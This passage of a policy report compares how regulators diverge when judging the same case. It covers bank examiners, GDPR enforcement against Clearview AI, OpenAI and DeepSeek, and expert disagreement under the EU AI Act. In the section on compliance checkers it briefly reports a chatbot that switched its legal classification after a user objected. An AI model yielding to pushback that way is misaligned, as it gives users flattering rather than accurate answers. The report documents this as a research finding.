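Examiners within the same agency also disagree with each other. Two of the same four researchers, with two new colleagues, studied this in *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), using the rotation of lead examiners among banks in the same area. They predicted each examination's rating from the bank's financial figures, then measured how far the examiner departed from the prediction. The average departure was 0.12 points, about 20% more than the gap between federal and state agencies.

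Some departures from the prediction reflect real information that the accounts leave out, such as a careless lending department. The team's simulation is a better guide to inconsistency because it isolates the effect of which examiner a bank happens to get. At each examination, a bank that deserved a 2 on its figures had a 4.2% chance of receiving a 3 or worse because of the examiner alone. Another 5% of these banks received an undeserved 1, and so less supervision than they should have had. By comparison, a bank rated 2 had a 6.7% chance of moving to a 3 for any reason.

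Much of the disagreement came from how examiners combined the six parts. Management, the most subjective part, accounted for about half of the overall rating. Examiners also gave different weights to the other parts, so two of them could agree on all six and still reach different overall ratings. Two AI regulators could likewise reach different verdicts on a hiring tool if they agreed that it had good training data and poor documentation but disagreed on which mattered more. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the study, adds that examiners treat even the relatively objective parts as matters of opinion.

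The gap between the two agencies is level noise between institutions, and it persists even though each agency's own examiners vary widely around its average. Merging the agencies would remove this gap but leave the variation among individual examiners.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

The gap varied widely from state to state, which let Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues test three possible causes: concern for the local economy, a lack of skill or money, and improper influence by banks.

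Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. The gap between federal and state ratings widened by about 50% when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and by about 20% when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. State examiners were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to be in difficulty. A state banking department has reason to worry that a harsh rating will lead to a closure, or to a takeover by an outside bank that cuts jobs and lending, while federal agencies have the whole country to consider.

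Staff quality also mattered, though less. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners gave ratings closer to the federal ones, but both results were only weakly significant. The total budget and the number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference. Training existing examiners may therefore do more for consistency than hiring new ones.

Agarwal and colleagues tested for a "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might later employ them. They used state examiners' CVs from a networking website to count how many had moved to jobs in finance. In states where more had done so, examiners were less lenient, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers conclude that banks hire good examiners and that good examiners are strict. This is plausible, but an examiner who wants a job at a bank may also benefit from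 a reputation for rigour. The evidence counts against the idea that job prospects make examiners lenient, but it is weaker on whether job prospects influence examiners at all.

Corruption convictions among officials and rankings of state integrity did not predict leniency either. Fees are harder to rule out. States charge banks for supervision based on bank size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge these banks nothing for examinations. The gap was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger. That would fit a regulator protecting its income, but large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch charters.

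### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' professional association, criticized a draft of the study in a letter (CSBS 2012). It said the researchers had never consulted a state regulator and had no evidence for the claim that banks had "captured" state examiners. The second criticism was correct. The draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues 2012) listed industry capture among the explanations, but Amit Seru, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the press article *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012) that the evidence was not conclusive. By 2013 the team had tested the idea more thoroughly and dropped it, and the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014 also reports no support for it.

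CSBS also objected that state and federal examiners do not work separately. They share findings, attend each other's meetings with banks and examine larger FDIC-supervised banks together. Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, agreed, saying that the difference was who signed the report. This is a fair description of the process, but cooperation does not explain the results, because it should make the two sets of ratings more alike. Independent examiners would probably have differed more. The findings were also the same when the researchers left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations are usual.

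California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, noted that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between visits. That could explain why any one bank received a worse rating from the federal examiner, but not why thousands of banks did so on average, because under a fixed rotation, conditions should not systematically worsen just before the federal visits. Haraf also saw bias because two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve. Their position gave the team access to the confidential ratings, which outsiders cannot easily get to check the analysis. CSBS said it lacked the data to challenge the calculations.

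Two smaller criticisms had some merit. The draft wrongly stated that ratings never change between examinations, and the later version says they rarely do. The study's opening example was the collapse of Washington Mutual, a savings bank supervised by two federal agencies, so it isn't evidence about state regulators. The researchers kept the example, which does show that federal agencies can disagree with each other too. CSBS supplied another case from the same crisis. In November 2008 Citigroup held a liquidity rating of 3, although its federal supervisor was close to having to shut its national banks for lack of funds. The supervisor explained that the rating was based on the bank's expected position after a rescue. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, replied that her agency did not rate banks that way.

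The strongest remaining objection is that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, so the rotation can show which agency is stricter but not which is right. State examiners may know that a local employer will recover or that a borrower always pays late.

### Was the stricter examiner right?

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared the gap between federal and state ratings with what happened to the banks. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the 2008 crisis, and where failed banks' assets sold at larger discounts. A bank whose past ratings gap was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank", with an overall rating of 4 or 5. This held after they accounted for the bank's past average rating and the size of the disagreement in either direction, so the direction of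 the gap mattered.

Before the rotation began, both agencies supervised each bank in every period. The study also found that once the agencies began to alternate, state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points compared with those of similar banks outside the rotation, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. This is probably because strict examiners lost some of their influence when they came only every other time, rather than because less frequent exams made the banks healthier.

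Most of these findings are correlations. A weak local economy could cause both bank failures and lenient ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that inferring causation requires further assumptions. They also note that the ideal number of failing banks is above zero, because banks that never take risks lend too little. In the published abstract, which is more cautious than the 2013 one, inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

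Stronger evidence comes from the financial crisis. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers about 3,600 state-chartered banks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Some were due a federal visit in the next 18 months only because a state examiner had come last. Before the crisis, these banks resembled those due a state visit in size, profits, capital and ratings.

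A federal examination in those months worsened a bank's average rating through 2013 by 0.22 points, more than twice the usual gap. It also made the bank 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.4%. The difference in ratings lasted until 2014 because supervisors were short of staff and concentrated on banks that already had bad ratings. An accident of scheduling in 2008 could therefore determine how closely regulators watched a bank for the next five years, and sometimes whether it survived.

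Strictness brought some benefits. Banks under strict examiners paid out less in dividends and admitted losses sooner, and those that failed closed more than a year earlier. These failures cost the deposit insurance fund about 9 percentage points less than the average of 22% of the bank's assets. But this estimate rests on 116 failed banks and is only weakly significant. Correia and colleagues add that strict examiners may have closed healthier banks, which would lower the average cost whether or not closing them was right. Banks under strict examiners also lent less, including to businesses that were less likely to default. The results suggest that state examiners left some insolvent banks open too long, but not that federal examiners were right every time the two disagreed.

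### Environmental law

American pollution law divides the work similarly, but the evidence is much weaker. Congress writes the statutes, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees them, and the states do most of the enforcing. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Must Improve Oversight of State Enforcement* (2011) reviewed programmes under three laws on air, water and waste. It concluded that the EPA "does not administer a consistent national enforcement program" and noted that earlier reviews had found widespread problems with state enforcement.

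An earlier audit by the same office compared air pollution penalties over 18 months. Penalties were higher in Michigan and in the EPA's Region 5, which covers Michigan and its neighbours, than in the other states and regions studied, according to FindLaw's *EPA Study Finds Region 5, Michigan Air Enforcement Tougher Than Other Regions*. Like national totals of fines, these figures cannot show whether officials were stricter or breaches were more serious. Either could explain why the federal office and one of its states both ranked high.

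*When Governments Regulate Governments*, summarised by Government Executive (2015), compared public and private facilities using records from 2001 to 2011 under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke the rules more often than private ones, yet were less likely to face fines or other sanctions. Even if every agency treated public and private offenders in this same way, penalty rates would differ between agencies wherever the share of public owners varied, as it does among the schools, hospitals and police forces that use AI.

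### What makes agencies differ

The banking and environmental studies point to five sources of difference, with varying degrees of support:

- Local interests have the best evidence. An authority that also answers for jobs and growth has a reason to go easy on local firms, especially in a recession. Hungary, for example, has made its Minister for Enterprise Development responsible for enforcing the AI Act.
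- Skill matters more than headcount in the banking data, though the effect is modest.
- Method can separate agencies that have the same facts, as when the FDIC and Citigroup's supervisor disagreed about whether to rate a bank as it was or as it would be after a rescue.
- Funding from fees could make an agency protective of the firms that pay them, but the researchers could not separate this from other effects of a bank's size.
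- The type of firm can matter, since regulators seem to be more reluctant to punish public bodies.

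## How differently have national authorities treated the same AI company?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer parallel to the AI Act than American bank supervision, in which examiners took turns with the same banks, because national authorities in about thirty countries have applied the same text since May 2018. Several have used it against AI companies. An authority can order a company to stop processing people's data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an office in the EU usually answers to one authority for the whole Union, but a company without an EU office can face all of them at once, as the American firm Clearview AI has.

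### Five complaints about one face database

Clearview sells searches of a face database. Its software copies photographs of people from public websites, converts each face into a set of numbers and stores the result. A client, such as a police force, uploads a photograph and receives similar faces with related data. The database holds tens of billions of images, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British appeal judgment.

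On 27 May 2021, four campaign groups complained about Clearview in five countries. Privacy International, whose *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes the complaints, went to the British and French authorities, the Hermes Centre to the Italian one, Homo Digitalis to the Greek one and noyb to the Austrian one. They argued that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the photographs, that the faces were sensitive biometric data, and that people never learned what was happening to their pictures. The British complaint relied on the UK's own version of the GDPR, which has almost the same wording, because the UK had left the EU.

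Real enforcement has rarely come this close to a same-file study, because the company, product, date and main arguments were the same in all five countries. The files differed slightly. The Greek complaint concerned a woman whose request for her own data Clearview had not met, and the Italian authority was also investigating on its own initiative after press reports. The Dutch authority, which received none of the five complaints, later brought its own case.

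| Authority | Decision | What it ordered | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | Stop collecting, and delete the data of people in Italy | €20 million |
| UK | May 2022 | Stop collecting, and delete the data of UK residents | £7.55 million (about €8.9 million); a tribunal quashed it in 2023, and a higher one revived the case in October 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | Stop collecting, and delete the data of people in Greece | €20 million |
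| France | October 2022, after an order in December 2021 | Stop collecting, and delete the data of people in France | €20 million, then €5.2 million in May 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Austria | May 2023 | Delete the data of the one person who complained | None |
| Netherlands (separate case) | May 2024 | End the breaches, or pay up to €5.1 million more | €30.5 million |

### A shared finding of illegality

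All six authorities found that Clearview had broken the law. The five in the EU agreed that it had no legal basis for processing the photographs. The Italian, Greek, Austrian and Dutch authorities also found that it had unlawfully processed biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. The authorities disagreed, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe.

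Clearview hardly defended itself in the EU, which made this agreement easier. CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee no SAN-2022-019* (2022) records that the company did not answer the French authority's order and had no representative at the session on its fine. Later authorities could also read the earlier decisions, so the six findings are not fully independent.

Clearview appealed only in Britain, where judges disagreed. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal quashed the fine. It accepted that Clearview's work was connected with monitoring people in the UK, but held that the law did not cover a company serving foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for state activities covers only matters that member states have kept for themselves, and does not extend to private companies that sell services to governments.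 It also interpreted "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting images for someone else to use later.

The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine was justified, and sent that question back to the lower tribunal. In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal allowed Clearview to appeal again, according to the British regulator's statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that Clearview denies both that it monitors anyone itself and that its work is sufficiently related to its clients' monitoring. If Clearview wins, the British regulator will have no power over conduct that five EU authorities have condemned. The ruling would not bind those authorities, and no court has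 tested their decisions in a similar way.

### Where the penalties differed

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and the amounts match largely because of the legal limit. For one set of linked breaches, the limit is €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. Clearview's turnover is very unlikely to have exceeded €500 million, the point above which the 4% rule would raise the limit, so €20 million was the most that any of the three could impose. An authority that thought €25 million was right would have imposed the same fine as one that thought €60 million was right.

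The French authority first ordered Clearview to stop and to delete the data within two months, and fined the company only after it ignored the order. The Italian authority imposed its order and fine together. A company that obeyed immediately might have paid nothing in France and €20 million in Italy.

Part of the gap between Britain's fine and the higher ones may come from different instructions to regulators rather than different judgement. In November 2021 the Information Commissioner proposed a fine of just over £17 million, close to the UK limit of £17.5 million, but six months later cut it by more than half. National law requires the British regulator to consider economic growth when it sets a fine, according to *Diverging fining policies of European DPAs*, a comparison of data protection authorities (DPAs) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The regulator's draft policy also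 allowed reductions for financial hardship.

The Dutch authority decided two years after the Italian one. By then, several other authorities had condemned the same conduct and Clearview had continued, which could justify a higher fine. But €30.5 million is above the usual limit, and 4% of turnover would reach that amount only for a company with sales of more than €760 million. The Dutch authority therefore almost certainly added together fines for separate breaches. *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities meet, lists several breaches that may have been fined separately, including a failure to inform people and two unanswered requests for access. If other authorities treated such breaches as linked, the limit applied to all of them together, and part of the difference in fines would come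 from how each authority counted breaches.

The difference between Austria and Greece is the hardest to explain. Both authorities were deciding a complaint made on behalf of one person under the same law, and both found the core processing illegal. The Greek authority banned Clearview from processing the data of anyone in the country and imposed the largest fine in its history. The Austrian authority protected only the complainant and imposed no fine, although it said it might order a general ban later. noyb's *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued* (2023) objected that everyone else in Austria was probably in the same position as the complainant.

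The Greek case involved an additional breach, because Clearview had not given the complainant her data, whereas the Austrian complainant had learned from an access request that Clearview held his image. That might justify a somewhat higher fine in Greece, but hardly the difference between no fine in Austria and the maximum in Greece. The Greek authority had considered a formal reprimand instead of a fine, according to two officials quoted in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom. It chose the maximum for its symbolic weight and did not expect Clearview to pay. The authority's previous record fine was €9.25 million, against the country's largest telecoms group, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*.

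Fischman's measure of inconsistency, the chance that two authorities picked at random would disagree, can be applied to the five countries where the groups complained. All ten possible pairs of authorities agreed that Clearview broke the law, but four pairs, or 40%, disagreed about whether to fine it. All four of those pairs include Austria, so the figure is only an illustration. The pattern still fits the sentencing studies, where judges who accepted the same verdict chose very different punishments.

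### Whether Clearview has paid

Solomon found that Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025. The company appears to have no offices or assets in the Union, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. The Greek authority tried to deliver its decision through the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company collected it. Italian officials also tried the consulate, and their state lawyers advised them to hire an American law firm. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*, Clearview did not formally object to the Dutch fine and so can no longer appeal, but this does not give the Dutch authority any assets to seize.

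Clearview has so far paid no fine in either Greece, which imposed the maximum, or Austria, which decided not to fine it. The orders also seem to have had little effect. In an earlier case, Clearview told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted some data, but it has said that it cannot tell which photographs show French residents and so cannot delete them.

Some authorities have looked for other ways to apply pressure. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and was examining whether its directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, whose regulator had issued the mildest decision against the company. Clearview's executives could face prison there, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025),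 so Austria may end up imposing the harshest penalty.

### The lead authority and the ChatGPT fine

Most large technology companies have an office in the EU, and for them the GDPR replaces parallel cases with one led by the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This lead authority investigates any processing that affects several countries and drafts the decision. Other authorities can object to the draft, and the EDPB settles any remaining disputes. This system, known as the "one-stop shop", prevents national authorities from reaching conflicting final decisions on the same case, but it makes the outcome depend on where the company has its main office.

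OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so each national authority could act on behalf of its own residents. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. The Garante soon lifted the ban, subject to conditions. Within weeks, OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to keep conversations out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

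Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations that spring, but none blocked the service. At this stage, each authority could decide for itself. Italian users lost access to ChatGPT for about a month, while French users kept it even though their authority had received at least five complaints.

The Garante continued its case, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis, told people too little about this, and failed to report the March 2023 breach or check users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

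By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, registered on 24 March 2023. On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority. A Rome court annulled the Italian decision on 18 March 2026. According to the news site PPC Land, which reported the full reasoning in May, the court ruled only on jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten objections.

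The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that move or create their main establishment during an investigation. Under that opinion, the case goes to the new lead authority unless the old one has already adopted a final decision. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, before Ireland took over, but reached its decision nine months after Ireland did.

The Garante argued that the rule covers only continuing breaches, and that OpenAI's breaches had ended before the company had an Irish establishment. The EDPB's own ChatGPT taskforce gave this argument some support. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the taskforce wrote in a footnote to a 2024 report that authorities should transfer pending cases where the breach is "continuing or continuous". The court rejected the distinction because judges would have to examine the breach before they could decide which authority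 was allowed to examine it. The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of the conduct should apply. The court replied that the law had not changed, only OpenAI's place of establishment. It added that other authorities with open investigations had passed their files to Ireland.

The court's rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company change its regulator in the middle of a case. The judge did not find that OpenAI intended this, and the company registered its subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, so it was not reacting to the ban. Still, any later investigation of the same case must start from the Irish authority's priorities. By March 2026 no European authority had a final decision in force about ChatGPT's launch, and nobody has settled whether the Italian findings were right.

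### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in Europe in January 2025. Like Clearview, the company behind it had no EU office. When the Garante asked how it handled personal data, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force more than a year later. The Irish authority began more cautiously, by writing to the company for information.

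In Germany, the Berlin data protection commissioner did not act until May, and on a different issue, the transfer of users' data to China. The commissioner asked the company to withdraw its app from German stores or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. When it did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, leaving them to decide whether to remove it. Regulators therefore banned the same app immediately in one country, sent a letter in another and, five months later, reported it to its distributors in a third.

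These differences don't prove that the authorities disagreed about the law. The Garante had already received an unhelpful reply when it decided, and the Berlin commissioner was pursuing a separate breach that takes longer to establish. But the result for users and the company depended on the country, as it had with ChatGPT. The early emergency measure may also reflect the Garante's style, since it used one against both products within days of opening each case.

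### What national fining policies would produce

Single cases can't show whether some authorities are consistently stricter than others. Published fining policies are more useful because they apply to any company. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the Dutch, Danish and Latvian authorities' policies shortly before the EDPB published common fining guidelines in 2022. All three authorities started from the same list of factors in the GDPR but calculated fines from them differently.

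| | How the authority set a starting fine | Standard fine for the gravest breaches, company with turnover of about €504 million |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A fixed amount for each of four categories of breach | €725,000 |
| Denmark | 5%, 10% or 20% of the legal maximum, with reductions for smaller companies | €4 million |
| Latvia | Daily turnover multiplied by a score for gravity | Up to €17.9 million |

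The Latvian figure is about 13 days of the company's turnover and nearly 25 times the Dutch one. Both are starting points that each authority could adjust. The Dutch authority could even exceed its bands, up to the legal maximum, if the standard range seemed unsuitable. The Forum notes that only a comparison of each authority's actual fines would show how often this happened.

The authorities also ranked breaches differently. The Danish policy treated a failure to cooperate with the regulator as one of the less serious breaches, which gives a starting fine of €500,000 for a company of this size. The Dutch policy treated it as one of the most serious, which suggests a starting fine of €725,000. For the worst misuse of data, however, the Danish starting fine would have been more than five times the Dutch one. Neither policy was stricter for every breach, so the difference is pattern noise written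 into official policy.

The authorities also differed, to a lesser extent, in how much weight they gave each factor. The British policy counted damage against a company only if people had suffered some harm, which could include distress, while the Danish policy could count a breach of people's rights as damage in itself. The Dutch authority raised a standard fine by half if a company repeated the same breach. The Danish authority gave breaches less weight as they aged and ignored those more than ten years old.

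Some of the variation lies outside the authorities' control. National law in Denmark and Estonia does not let the data protection authority impose fines. The Danish authority must recommend an amount to the police, and a court decides. So even if the Danish authority follows a fining scale exactly, the final fine can differ from the amount it recommended.

### Enforcement styles and the limits of the figures

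Authorities also differ in how often they choose to fine. In a survey of 18 authorities, almost half reported a strategy of strong deterrence, but many of these lacked the staff or expertise to carry it out. The survey covered fewer than two thirds of the countries that apply the GDPR, and authorities may report more ambitious strategies than they follow in practice.

According to PPC Land, Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025, carried out 244 inspections and began 88 proceedings that could lead to a fine, but imposed only two fines, worth €47,000 in total. The authority blames its paper-based procedure, which requires defendants to submit physical originals and copies, and has proposed a new law. Across all the countries, about 1.3% of cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. A company in Portugal was much less likely to be fined, although national authorities may count cases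 differently.

Ireland imposes the largest fines, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, but critics regard it as slow and lenient. The group noyb said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had announced against large companies, with billions of euros still under appeal. On AI, however, the Irish authority has obtained results without fines, so a comparison based on fines would leave them out. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, a pause that lasted almost a year. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

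The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026), from the law firm CMS, is the most complete public list of fines. It covers 2,685 fines with full details up to March 2026, worth €6.11 billion in total. Spain has imposed the most fines for seven years in a row, followed by Italy, Romania and Poland, but Ireland imposed nine of the ten largest. Totals like these are a poor guide to strictness because a single fine can distort them. Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta alone raises the average from about €1.83 million to €2.28 million.

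CMS warns that the real number of fines is probably much higher than its list shows, because countries differ in how many they publish. In some countries, publication is itself a penalty that the authority must justify. An authority that publishes every small fine for a badly placed security camera will look stricter in the data than one that fines often but names few companies. The list also leaves out cases where an authority found a breach but chose not to fine, as Austria's did with Clearview.

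## How much inconsistency should be expected under AI rules?

National authorities have decided too few cases under the AI Act for anyone to measure how often they disagree. A forecast therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, mainly an audit of New York City's law on automated hiring tools and experiments in which experts judged the same AI systems.

### Four open terms

Four terms will decide many cases about high-risk systems, and the Act leaves each of them partly open.

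The first is "high-risk" itself. The Act defines it mostly by listing uses, which settles many cases in advance, but experts still disagree about the others. For *ExploreGen* (2024), three compliance experts rated the risk level of the same AI uses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. A kappa of 0.49 means about 66% agreement if the experts used three levels equally often and about 75% if they mostly used two, so a pair of experts probably disagreed on a quarter to a third of the uses. One disputed use was a system that identifies suspects in video footage for the police. Its proposed label was high-risk, but two of the three experts thought it belonged among the banned practices. The ratings predate the Commission's guidelines on the bans, which might have settled some of these disputes.

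Companies have to classify their own systems before any authority sees them. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of one large industrial company do this with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who worked without supervision, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, most commonly with deciding whether other EU product law required an outside assessment of the system. In supervised sessions, some employees misread the question about banned practices and considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Each person classified a different system, so the study does not measure how often people agree.

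Free online compliance checkers are another source of variation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined twelve of them. One chatbot classified the same system as banned when the chatbot ran on an older language model and as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. In another conversation, it changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. Two questionnaires worded the same ban differently. One treated any real-time biometric identification as banned, while the other asked only about its use by law enforcement in public places. The tools' answers are not legally binding, but they will influence the paperwork that authorities receive.

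A provider can escape the high-risk rules by showing that a listed system poses no "significant risk". The exemption, which *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) quotes, covers a system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Legislators assessed risk in the abstract when they drew up the categories, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, so the provider has to apply the exemption to its own product. For software that highlights "relevant" experience on a CV, whether the exemption applies depends on how closely recruiters follow the highlights. Two authorities could easily assume different things about this if neither has watched recruiters at work.

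A "substantial modification" is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. Suppose an employer retrains a licensed CV-ranking tool on records of its own past hires. If the Irish authority considers the change substantial and the Italian authority does not, the Irish authority would hold the employer to the provider's duties, while the Italian authority would hold the vendor to them. There seems to be no published measurement of how often experts agree on when this term or "significant risk" applies.

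The last term concerns human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk and the setting. One authority could accept a button that lets recruiters override a ranking, while another could ask for evidence that recruiters ever use it. Only five of the twelve tools that Tao and colleagues examined cover this duty, while ten cover the bans and the high-risk category.

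### Experts with the same file

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a same-file study under the AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring tools. Each excerpt concerned one duty, such as risk management, data governance or human oversight. Six people with legal training scored the excerpts for likely compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three people scoring each excerpt.

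The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Alpha works like kappa but can account for how far apart two scores are. If Marino and colleagues calculated it from squared differences, two experts' scores for the same file typically differed by about 1.2 points. One expert gave a credit-scoring file a 1, while the other two each gave it a 5. The experts disagreed most on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

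Much of the gap comes from two of the six experts, one much harsher than the others and one much more lenient. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786, so disagreement relative to chance falls by almost 40%. That share is a rough upper estimate of the level noise, because removing the two experts also removed their unusual reactions to particular files. The remaining disagreement is mostly pattern noise.

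Language models predicted the median of the three expert scores well, and the best model came within one point of it on 113 of the 120 files. This suggests that the experts' scores varied around a common view of most files, and that the law gave them some guidance. But a model wrote the excerpts under instructions to plant particular breaches, and real documentation may be much less clear.

Another exercise suggests which duties authorities are most likely to read alike. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. Their kappa was 0.69, which implies that pairs of raters agreed on at least 79% of the requirements. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements involving AI-specific risks. The raters had the same professional background, and the paper warns that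 their agreement measures consistency, not whether they read the law correctly.

Officials may do better or worse than these experts. An authority can ask a company questions, and several officials usually check a decision before the authority issues it. But the six legal experts had attended the same training session, which officials in 27 countries have not.

### The New York audit

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, an AI hiring law, since July 2023. The law requires employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to commission a yearly independent audit for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025.

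The department checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If each problem concerned a different company, the department flagged 3% of the companies and the Comptroller's staff flagged 53%. Fischman's limits for two deciders then imply that they disagreed on 16 to 18 of the 32 companies, or at least half. If some companies had several problems, that minimum would be lower.

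The two reviews had different purposes, which accounts for part of the gap. The auditors were looking for weaknesses in the department's work and could count a potential breach without proving it, while the department would have to defend a penalty against the employer. But the auditors also found that the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so much of the gap probably came from the department's less thorough checks. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer could owe up to about $550,000 for a year-long breach, or nothing, depending on which reading applied.

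Few cases reached the department, which relied on complaints. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Employers also decide whether the law covers them, since it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote an early study of the law, said this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

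### Standards, precedents and staff in late 2026

European authorities start with less guidance than the New York department had. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would tell a company in detail how to meet each duty, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. These standards are late, and until they are ready each authority must decide for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" training data. The Commission has published guidelines on the bans and on the definition of an AI system, but Tao and colleagues, writing in September 2026, could cite only a draft of its guidelines on high-risk classification.

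There are no precedents on the high-risk duties either, because those duties do not apply yet. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast this with medical devices, where regulators have decades of practice with a similar system of risk classes. Many countries have also been slow to create the powers and posts that enforcement needs. In April 2026, Cullen International found a national AI law in force in only three of the 19 countries it surveyed.

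In September 2026, Denmark's agency for digital government announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No fine by a national authority under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. Unpublished fines may exist, because authorities do not publish every decision, as the record of data protection fines shows. The lack of known fines is also weak evidence of how strict authorities will be, since most of the duties they will police do not apply yet.

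### How disagreement builds up along the enforcement chain

Each step of a case gives two authorities another chance to diverge. Suppose that both receive the same file. They agree on the classification in 80% of cases, on whether there is a breach in 85%, and on the remedy in 85%. If the steps are independent, they agree throughout in

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.58,

or about 58% of cases. Inconsistency over the whole chain is then 42%, although no single step produces more than 20%.

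The numbers are illustrative, but the rates of 15% and 20% for a single step fall between two that researchers have measured elsewhere. Federal and state bank examiners disagreed on at least about 10% of ratings, and New York asylum judges disagreed on at least 29% of claims.

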